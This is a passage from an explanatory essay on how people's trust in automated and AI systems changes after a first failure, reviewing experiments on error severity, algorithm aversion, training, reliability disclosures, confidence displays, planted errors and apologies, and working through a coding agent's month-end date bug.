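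### Severe errors and easy tasks

Freel and colleagues asked some participants to imagine screening images for a military security team and others to imagine protecting children on social media. A separate group had already rated the false alarms as severe or minor. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

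In the separate comparisons, the only significant differences were in the military setting, between a severe error at the end and either a minor error or none. Freel and colleagues report no significant difference between a severe error at the end and one at the beginning. Their data therefore support an effect of severity better than the combined effect of severity and lateness that they emphasise.

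Reacting more strongly to a severe error than to a minor one can be sensible. A severe error is evidence of how much harm a system's failures can do, though it is no better evidence than a minor one of how often the system fails. A user deciding whether to rely on the system needs to know both.

The same mistake can reduce trust by different amounts, depending on whether the user acts on it. In Yang's experiment, trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led people to drop a correct answer, but by 3.7 points when they ignored the advice and kept their answer. People who catch an error before it does any harm may therefore learn less from it than they should.

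Errors on easy tasks may also reduce trust more. According to Mishler, a 2006 study by Poornima Madhavan and colleagues found that an aid's failures on detection tasks reduced trust more when people could easily do the tasks themselves than when the tasks were difficult. Similarly, Yang found that wrong advice reduced trust slightly more when the participant's own first answer had been right, though this difference was only marginally significant.

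Losing trust in a system's harder work after it fails an easy task makes sense if machines find the same things hard as people do. Someone who sees a calculator get 2 + 2 wrong will not ask it for a square root. But this reasoning doesn't hold for systems whose abilities are unlike a person's. An AI system that can summarise a long report may still miscount the letters in a word, so the miscount is poor evidence about the quality of the summary.

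Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people rely less on an AI tool after seeing it fail at easy tasks than at hard ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a tool that draws diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant.

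People rated AI's expected usefulness slightly lower after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones, but their bids hardly differed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the bids were similar because both patterns were easy to spot, so people could predict the tool's behaviour either way. The diagrams also ranged only from three to seven boxes, and a person might not find a seven-box diagram much harder than a three-box one. Mishler had a similar problem in a driving experiment. He expected failures at night to reduce trust less than failures in daylight, but the students didn't find the night drives harder, so the experiment could not test the idea.

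### Giving up a system that still works

Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is harder to notice than overtrust because it rarely causes an accident that anyone investigates. Instead, it makes people work more slowly than they need to or ignore good advice.

"Algorithm aversion" is people's tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and to punish it more harshly than a human adviser for the same mistakes. *When Algorithms Err* reports a lasting loss of reliance after a single error. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* describes a milder case, in which 68 people rated a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and only the third answer was wrong. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. Laplace's rule gives much the same pattern, with the estimated chance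 that the next answer is wrong falling from 40 per cent after the error to 9 per cent after 17 more correct answers. Some participants still voiced distrust at the end, and a little of that was justified, because the estimate would have been 4.5 per cent if all 20 answers had been correct.

The bids for the diagram tool allow a rough estimate of under-trust in money. If the reward is 50 cents and someone cares only about the average return, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents to them, and one that works half the time is worth up to 25 cents.

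| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value of using the tool | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People undervalued the best tool most. Bids fell by only 6 cents where the value fell by 20, so trust also had poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense of how well it distinguishes levels of capability. But bids may also have been low because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted their ability to do it, or because some people dislike gambling. Everybody saw at least one error, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the shortfall was due to the first error.

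A modest fall in trust can end a person's use of a system. In 1994 Lee and Moray found that operators tend to use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job, and to work by hand when they trust themselves more. An operator whose trust in the automation is only just above their self-confidence may therefore abandon it after one fault, while an operator whose trust is far above their self-confidence may lose the same amount of trust and keep using it. This could be why a late error in Kahr's experiment lowered trust without significantly lowering reliance, since trust had had longer to grow.

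Abandoning a system also removes the evidence that might restore trust in it. Someone who gives up on a new tool after two successes and a failure is left with an estimated failure rate of 40 per cent and never sees the correct answers that would have lowered it. Participants in most of these experiments had to keep looking at the system's output, so their trust could recover. Outside the laboratory people can stop using a system, so the experiments probably understate how long under-trust lasts.

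People can also fail to use good advice without having seen any particular error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9 per cent of the chances the AI gave them to correct a wrong answer, and that the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they were initially right. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't establish which mistake did more harm. They do suggest that designers need to consider people's failure to use good advice as well as their tendency to follow wrong advice.

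### Why trusting everything less is not calibration

After a first failure, a user could trust the whole system a little less or work out where it fails. Both responses can produce the same trust rating, but they lead to very different results.

Suppose a system handles 100 tasks, of which 80 are routine and 20 unusual. It fails on 1 per cent of the routine tasks and 20 per cent of the unusual ones. As in the earlier example, a missed failure wastes 100 minutes, and a 2-minute check always finds the error. Doing a task by hand takes 10 minutes. The user has just noticed a failure for the first time, on an unusual task.

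| What the user does next | Average minutes lost over 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Relies on the system as before | 480 |
| Does everything by hand | 1,000 |
| Checks every output | 200 |
| Checks only the unusual tasks | 120 |

A general loss of trust is a reasonable first reaction, because checking everything is much better than ignoring the failure. But the user then spends 160 minutes checking routine work, which saves only 80 minutes. A user who gives up on the system loses more than twice as much time as one who never noticed the failure.

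A user's overall trust could be exactly right while they relied on the system in the wrong places. The system in this example is wrong 4.8 per cent of the time, but a user who assumed that rate for every task would trust it far too little on routine work and far too much on the rest. A driver who has seen a car miss a construction site needs to watch more closely near construction sites, and perhaps near similar obstacles, but not on every empty stretch of motorway.

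One failure seldom gives the user enough information to tell where the system is reliable and where it isn't. The driver doesn't know whether the car missed the barriers because of their shape, the narrowed lane or the low sun, and each cause would call for caution in different places. This is harder still with AI tools because, as Anthis and colleagues note, people who have watched a system do one task often can't predict from that how it will do another. Patricia Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, found that people became more tolerant of errors as they got used to an AI system, and that this tolerance was not always appropriate. A user's trust may return after a first failure because they have learned where the system goes wrong, or only because they have stopped thinking about the failure.

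## What helps users judge reliability before and after a first failure

Users can learn little about where a system will fail from a clean record, and only slightly more from a single failure. Trainers, employers and designers have tried several ways of giving them better information. A good method should help people detect failures while preserving the benefit of the system when it is right. Making people do all the work by hand, for example, would expose the system's failures but lose that benefit. A change in trust ratings alone does not show that a method works.

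### Meeting failures in training

Trainers can let people experience their first failure in a simulator, where it does no harm. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tried this in two experiments published in 2008, each with 24 participants using the simulated life-support system. The researchers warned all participants that the aid could fail, but only one group in each experiment saw it fail during training.

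In one experiment, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only warned that it could fail. The first group later opened more of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, but they did not check the system more often while the aid was reporting no fault. About a fifth of all the participants later followed a wrong diagnosis, and those five errors are too few to show much about whether the training prevented any.

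The other experiment, in Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used missed alarms instead. During an hour of practice, the aid missed two of ten faults. Participants wrote down every fault they found, and every 20 minutes the experimenter went over their results with them, so anyone who had missed a fault found out. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

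| | Only heard a warning | Practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on readings per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the aid's first miss in the test | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to catch its second miss | 22% | 18% |
| Necessary readings opened to verify a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice made people much better at catching the first miss in the test, though each group had only about ten people. The practised group also made about five more clicks a minute. The gap had closed by the second miss, presumably because the other group had by then experienced a real failure. The practised group did equally well on both misses, so the second was probably no easier to spot. The share of the other group who overlooked the miss fell from 80 to 22 per cent, which therefore supports the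 first-failure effect in the performance sense, as does the Berlin group's 2010 result on wrong diagnoses.

None of this helped participants reject the wrong diagnosis. By then all of them had experienced two misses during the test, whatever their training, and about three quarters still followed the aid. Those who followed it had opened 49 per cent of the readings needed for earlier diagnoses, compared with 89 per cent for those who rejected it.

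People apparently treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate systems, although one aid provided both. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, who found that distrust of one function spreads to others. Trusting each function separately is usually well calibrated, since a missed alarm is weak evidence about diagnoses. But it makes training harder, because the training has to include every kind of failure that matters, and a kind nobody thought of will still surprise people.

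### Telling people to be careful

Practice takes time and a simulator, so an employer may prefer to tell staff to check. Skitka tested several versions of this advice with 144 students in the same simple flight simulation as before. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest in pairs. The aid gave no prompt for six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told others that they had to. A third group also had to verify, but the researchers explained to them what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

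Students who had learned that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to verify followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. The group with the explanation followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second person made a difference. No measure reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka and colleagues (2000) reach the same conclusions about training and crews in the published version, *Automation bias and errors*.

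The prompt probably failed because it appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to check. The explanation at least described what a commission error looks like. It is less surprising that the explanation didn't reduce omissions, because nothing signals a person to check for them. Even with the explanation, students followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Skitka gives no figures for ordinary events in this experiment, so we can't tell whether more careful students lost any of the aid's benefit.

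Other evidence on instructions is mixed. Thackray and Touchstone's radar watchers and the Berlin students of 2010 seem to have followed their instructions, but neither experiment had a comparison group without them, whereas Skitka's experiment directly compared several versions of the instructions. However, students participating for course credit may follow an instruction less faithfully than engineers who trained for two days and passed a test. A specific warning can work better than a general one, as Bowden and colleagues found by telling people when to expect low reliability.

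### Stating how reliable the system is

An employer could also give users the system's failure rate, which they can't work out from a short record without failures. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. An aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine and was right on 83 per cent of images. At one setting, it raised a false alarm on 12 per cent of the images without a mine. At the other, it did so on 24 per cent but missed fewer mines. Everybody knew that the aid was imperfect, but only half learned which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

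The informed group trusted the aid more but was no better at telling mines from other objects. The information did keep their willingness to report a mine nearly constant when the aid raised more false alarms, whereas uninformed people became more willing to report one.

The users could have made better use of the information. At the low setting, 13 per cent of the boxes were false alarms and 20 per cent of the images without a box contained a mine, compared with 21 and 12 per cent at the high setting. A well-calibrated user would have searched the images without a box harder at the low setting and doubted the boxes more at the high one. The wording may have made this difficult. It gave the share of all trials with a false alarm as 12 or 24 per cent, which was double the true share because half of the images contained a mine.

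The aid also brought little benefit. People got 81 or 82 per cent of the images right with it, and 84 per cent in the second of two rounds without it. The informed group's higher trust therefore did not improve their performance, and it is hard to say whether that level of trust was more appropriate.

Understating a system's reliability, which some designers may be tempted to do to keep people alert, can leave users with a lasting misjudgement while barely changing their behaviour. *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* reports two experiments, lasting two and four days, with automation that was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers told some participants it was 60 per cent reliable, others 75 and others 90. Those told 90 per cent corrected their view after the first day, but those told 60 per cent still underrated the automation at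 the end. The groups differed little in how they used it.

### Showing people an AI system's limitations

Developers of AI systems often describe typical errors to users before they start work. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this practice on 418 British adults in October 2025. Participants viewed an AI system's predictions for 15 skin lesions and rated their trust in each prediction and its likely accuracy. For every lesion, they all saw a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the system, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

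In the introductions, one group saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of doubtful predictions, and one saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot even though the lesion was the same. The researchers then compared people's ratings with several measures of the system's actual performance, such as the share of its predictions that were right.

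The examples made no reliable difference to calibration, whether they were flattering or unflattering. People who had learned about the system's weakness differed from those who saw no examples, but only in their ratings of individual cases and only on some performance measures. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how trusting people had been at the start.

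The set of 15 lesions a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how closely their trust ratings of individual cases matched the system's performance, while the introductions explained only about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions in their own set were. The result could also come from how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a rating and the system's performance. Because performance varied between the sets, this distance would vary even if everybody gave the same ratings. The set of lesions explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

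The researchers also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they never learned which predictions were right. The experiment is better evidence about the introductions than about learning over time. Its null result for examples is believable given the number of participants. However, that result concerns ratings, not decisions, and a person might rate two predictions the same but check only one.

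The disclosed weakness was also hard to act on, because somebody looking at a picture of a mole can't see whether a slightly different photograph would have produced another answer. A warning that a car can't handle roadworks is more useful, because drivers can see roadworks.

### Showing confidence case by case

A system that can estimate its own chance of being wrong could show that estimate with each output, so that users know which outputs to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tried this with 30 flying instructors. Each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with a neural-network-based aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

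The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This display has stronger support than the measures discussed so far, because avoiding a stall depends on both using the aid when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. But each group had only 15 pilots, and no group flew without reliability information. The experiment also covered many approaches, so its results are not specifically about the first failure.

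Displays of this kind may help drivers too. In *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) used a driving simulator to compare a continuous display of the automation's reliability, a simple warning six seconds before a failure, and no display. Drivers took over better with either the display or the warning than with neither. When cues outside the car suggested that a failure might be coming, drivers appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the warning.

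All this depends on whether the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, five of them wrong, and marks ten as doubtful. As in the earlier examples, a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error wastes 100 minutes.

| What the user checks | Errors caught, out of 5 | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 |
| Everything | 5 | 200 |
| The ten marked outputs, if four of the errors are among them | 4 | 120 |
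| The ten marked outputs, if the marks are unrelated to the errors | 0.5 on average | 470 |

Checking only the outputs that a system marks as doubtful is better than checking everything if the marks are accurate. If the marks are uninformative, it is barely better than checking nothing, and may be worse in practice because users may assume that unmarked outputs are correct. Silent failures are hard to catch this way because a system that doesn't detect its own error will usually show no doubt about it. Confidence displays therefore protect users best against errors that the system partly detects.

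The display also has to attract attention. The letters DR on the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver were a crude signal that its position was unreliable, and nobody read them. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* describes a study in which seventy people inspected roads for potholes, either by hand or by relying on a drone. Unlike Skitka's "Verify", the cue in this study appeared only when a program detected signs in people's choices that they were trusting the drone too much or too little. Cues of this kind have improved calibration compared with no cue. But the program can detect that someone relies on the drone too much only if it has data on how well the drone is performing.

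### Giving the work back for a while

Unlike displays, doing the task by hand may help a person whose mind is elsewhere. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used the familiar three-task flight simulation with an automated engine monitor, over three half-hour sessions. One group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Everyone else left it automated throughout.

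Everybody was poor at detecting automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures afterward than before. In one group, only people who had done badly were given manual work, so part of their improvement could be regression to the mean. That can't explain the improvement in the other group, where everybody did manual work.

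The automation still monitored the engines for 80 of the 90 minutes, so most of its benefit remained. But the ten minutes of manual monitoring were a burden on people who already had two other tasks. A pilot might take this on during a quiet stretch of cruise, but it would be a bad idea during a landing.

It isn't clear why the period of manual control helped. It may have refreshed people's memory of what a malfunction looks like, or broken up a long watch. Drivers in Nkusi and colleagues' study, who had often taken over when their car announced a limit, also responded sooner to a failure without a warning. People in the engine experiment encountered failures throughout, so it shows that manual work restores monitoring that has lapsed. It is reasonable to guess that manual work would also help someone who has never seen the system fail, but the experiment didn't test this.

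### Planting errors

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so security agencies use software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If a screener doesn't react, a message reveals the planted image. An employer could similarly insert known errors into an automated system's output.

In the earlier gauge example, five of 100 readings come from a faulty machine, and an operator who makes as few mistakes as possible will miss about 3.4 of them because faults are so rare. Suppose a supervisor adds 27 planted faults, so that about a quarter of all readings show a fault. An operator who adjusts to the new rate will lower the cut-off from about 125 to about 115 and miss only 1.6 of the five real faults. False alarms will rise from fewer than one to about six.

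The operator therefore catches about two more real faults, but reads 27 extra gauges and raises five more false alarms. That would be well worth it when screening hand luggage for weapons, but not when checking spelling. The calculation also assumes that planted faults look just like real ones. If operators can tell them apart, they may learn to catch only the planted ones.

Planted errors also let the employer measure how many of them staff catch. Nobody knows how many real silent failures have slipped through, but if staff find 12 of 20 planted ones, they probably miss a good many real ones of the same kind. The Berlin training results suggest that the kind of error matters, and that planting wrong diagnoses would do little to help staff notice missed alarms. Somebody also has to remove each planted error before it does harm, which is easy with an X-ray and harder with code that a colleague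 has started to build on.

### Telling people that an error happened

Users can learn from a silent failure only if someone or something reveals it. In the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, learning the correct answer after each conversation helped people use good advice and resist bad advice. Few other measures have been shown to do both.

At work, people may learn of a system's error months late and hear nothing about its successes. If a company bulletin lists three errors by a new system, staff can't tell whether it fails three times in a hundred or three times in a hundred thousand. Including the number of outputs would let them estimate the failure rate, and including the number that someone checked would be better still.

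### Apologies and denials

People who have let someone down often apologise or deny the fault, and researchers have had machines do the same. The idea comes from a 2004 study by Peter Kim and colleagues, in which people watched videos of job applicants accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Apologies repaired trust better when the lapse looked like incompetence, and denials worked better when it looked like dishonesty.

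In *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, Quinn (2018) tested whether this holds for automation. Seventy-four students played taxi drivers who chose customers with the help of an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. After each failure, a message presented it as a lapse of either competence or integrity and contained either an apology or a denial. Apologies repaired trust better after failures of competence than after failures of integrity, as with the job applicants. After denials, trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of failure.

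Every student saw one kind of message or the other, so the experiment can't show whether an apology works better than silence. Quinn cites a 2015 study by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which an apology or a promise from a simulated robot guide did influence whether people relied on it again, but only if it came immediately before their next decision.

An apology can restore trust without making it better calibrated. Under Laplace's rule, an apology should not change the user's estimated chance of another failure, because it is not a success. Quinn's aid was equally reliable whatever its messages contained, and a message that raises trust in such an aid can just as easily raise it too far as bring it to the right level. The finding about timing is a little worrying for the same reason, since the timing of an apology doesn't change what users know about the robot.

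Apologies could still be useful where trust has fallen too far. A user who would otherwise abandon a good system after one mistake may keep using it long enough to see it succeed, and can then base their trust on its performance rather than on the apology. An apology is no substitute for fixing the fault, which makes the system less likely to fail again.

### Explaining where an error will recur

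An explanation is more useful than an apology if it helps the user recognise when the system is likely to fail again. The driving experiment by Hopkins offers some indirect support. Drivers had their hands on the wheel sooner, and were more aware of the situation, when something outside the car suggested that a failure might occur than when nothing did. An explanation can make an unpredictable failure predictable by teaching users which cues matter. However, the skin-lesion experiment suggests that an explanation will do little if users can't recognise the conditions in which the system is likely to fail.

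Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that works out when a monthly subscription renews. The agent's code adds one to the month. A subscription that starts on 15 January renews on 15 February, and the test passes. But if it starts on 31 January, the code calculates 31 February, which doesn't exist, and rolls over to 3 March. The programmer finds out when a customer asks why the February payment never went out.

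When the programmer reports the problem, the agent will probably apologize, correct the function and offer an explanation of the cause. The explanation may be wrong even if it sounds right, but the programmer can test it. If the bug is that the code rolls over into the next month, the old version should give 1 May for a subscription starting on 31 March and the correct date for one starting on 15 March. If both predictions hold, the programmer has learned something about where the agent goes wrong.

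Suppose the programmer had checked 65 earlier pieces of the agent's code, five of which dealt with dates, and found them all correct. Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how the programmer groups these pieces.

| Record | Right | Wrong | Estimated chance that the next output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, before the failure | 65 | 0 | 1.5% |
| All code, after the failure | 65 | 1 | 2.9% |
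| Date code, after the failure | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| All other code, after the failure | 60 | 0 | 1.6% |

Under the same assumptions as before, a check is worth making when the chance of an error is above 2 per cent. A programmer who makes one estimate for all the agent's work would start checking everything, while one who estimates date code separately would check that and treat the rest as before. The agent's long clean record had made it easy to overlook how little the programmer knew about its reliability on date code. Even before the failure, the agent's five successes on those tasks, taken alone, gave an estimated 14 per cent chance of error, so there was already a case for checking date code.

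Those five successes were also weaker evidence of reliability than they seemed if the tests behind them used dates in the middle of the month. A calibrated programmer therefore retests the date code already in use with 31 January and 29 February, and tests new date code with those dates and the days when the clocks change. The programmer keeps the same checks as before for page layouts, text formatting and database queries that involve no dates.

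How far to extend the suspicion is a matter of judgement. The agent may be weak only on month ends, on calendars in general, or on any rule with awkward exceptions, such as the back-to-back classes that nearly everyone missed in the coding experiment. Checking a few outputs of each kind would help the programmer decide. Dividing the record too finely is also a mistake, because every category would then contain one or two outputs and look dangerous. The programmer has reason to separate dates from page layouts because the cause of the failure applies to dates and not to layouts.

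By the same rule, the programmer can stop making extra checks on the date code after another 92 correct outputs in a row. Few people will stay careful for that long, especially as renewed checking may fade after a single success. Adding the awkward dates to the automatic tests is safer, because the tests will check them every time, even if nobody remembers the customer who wasn't billed.
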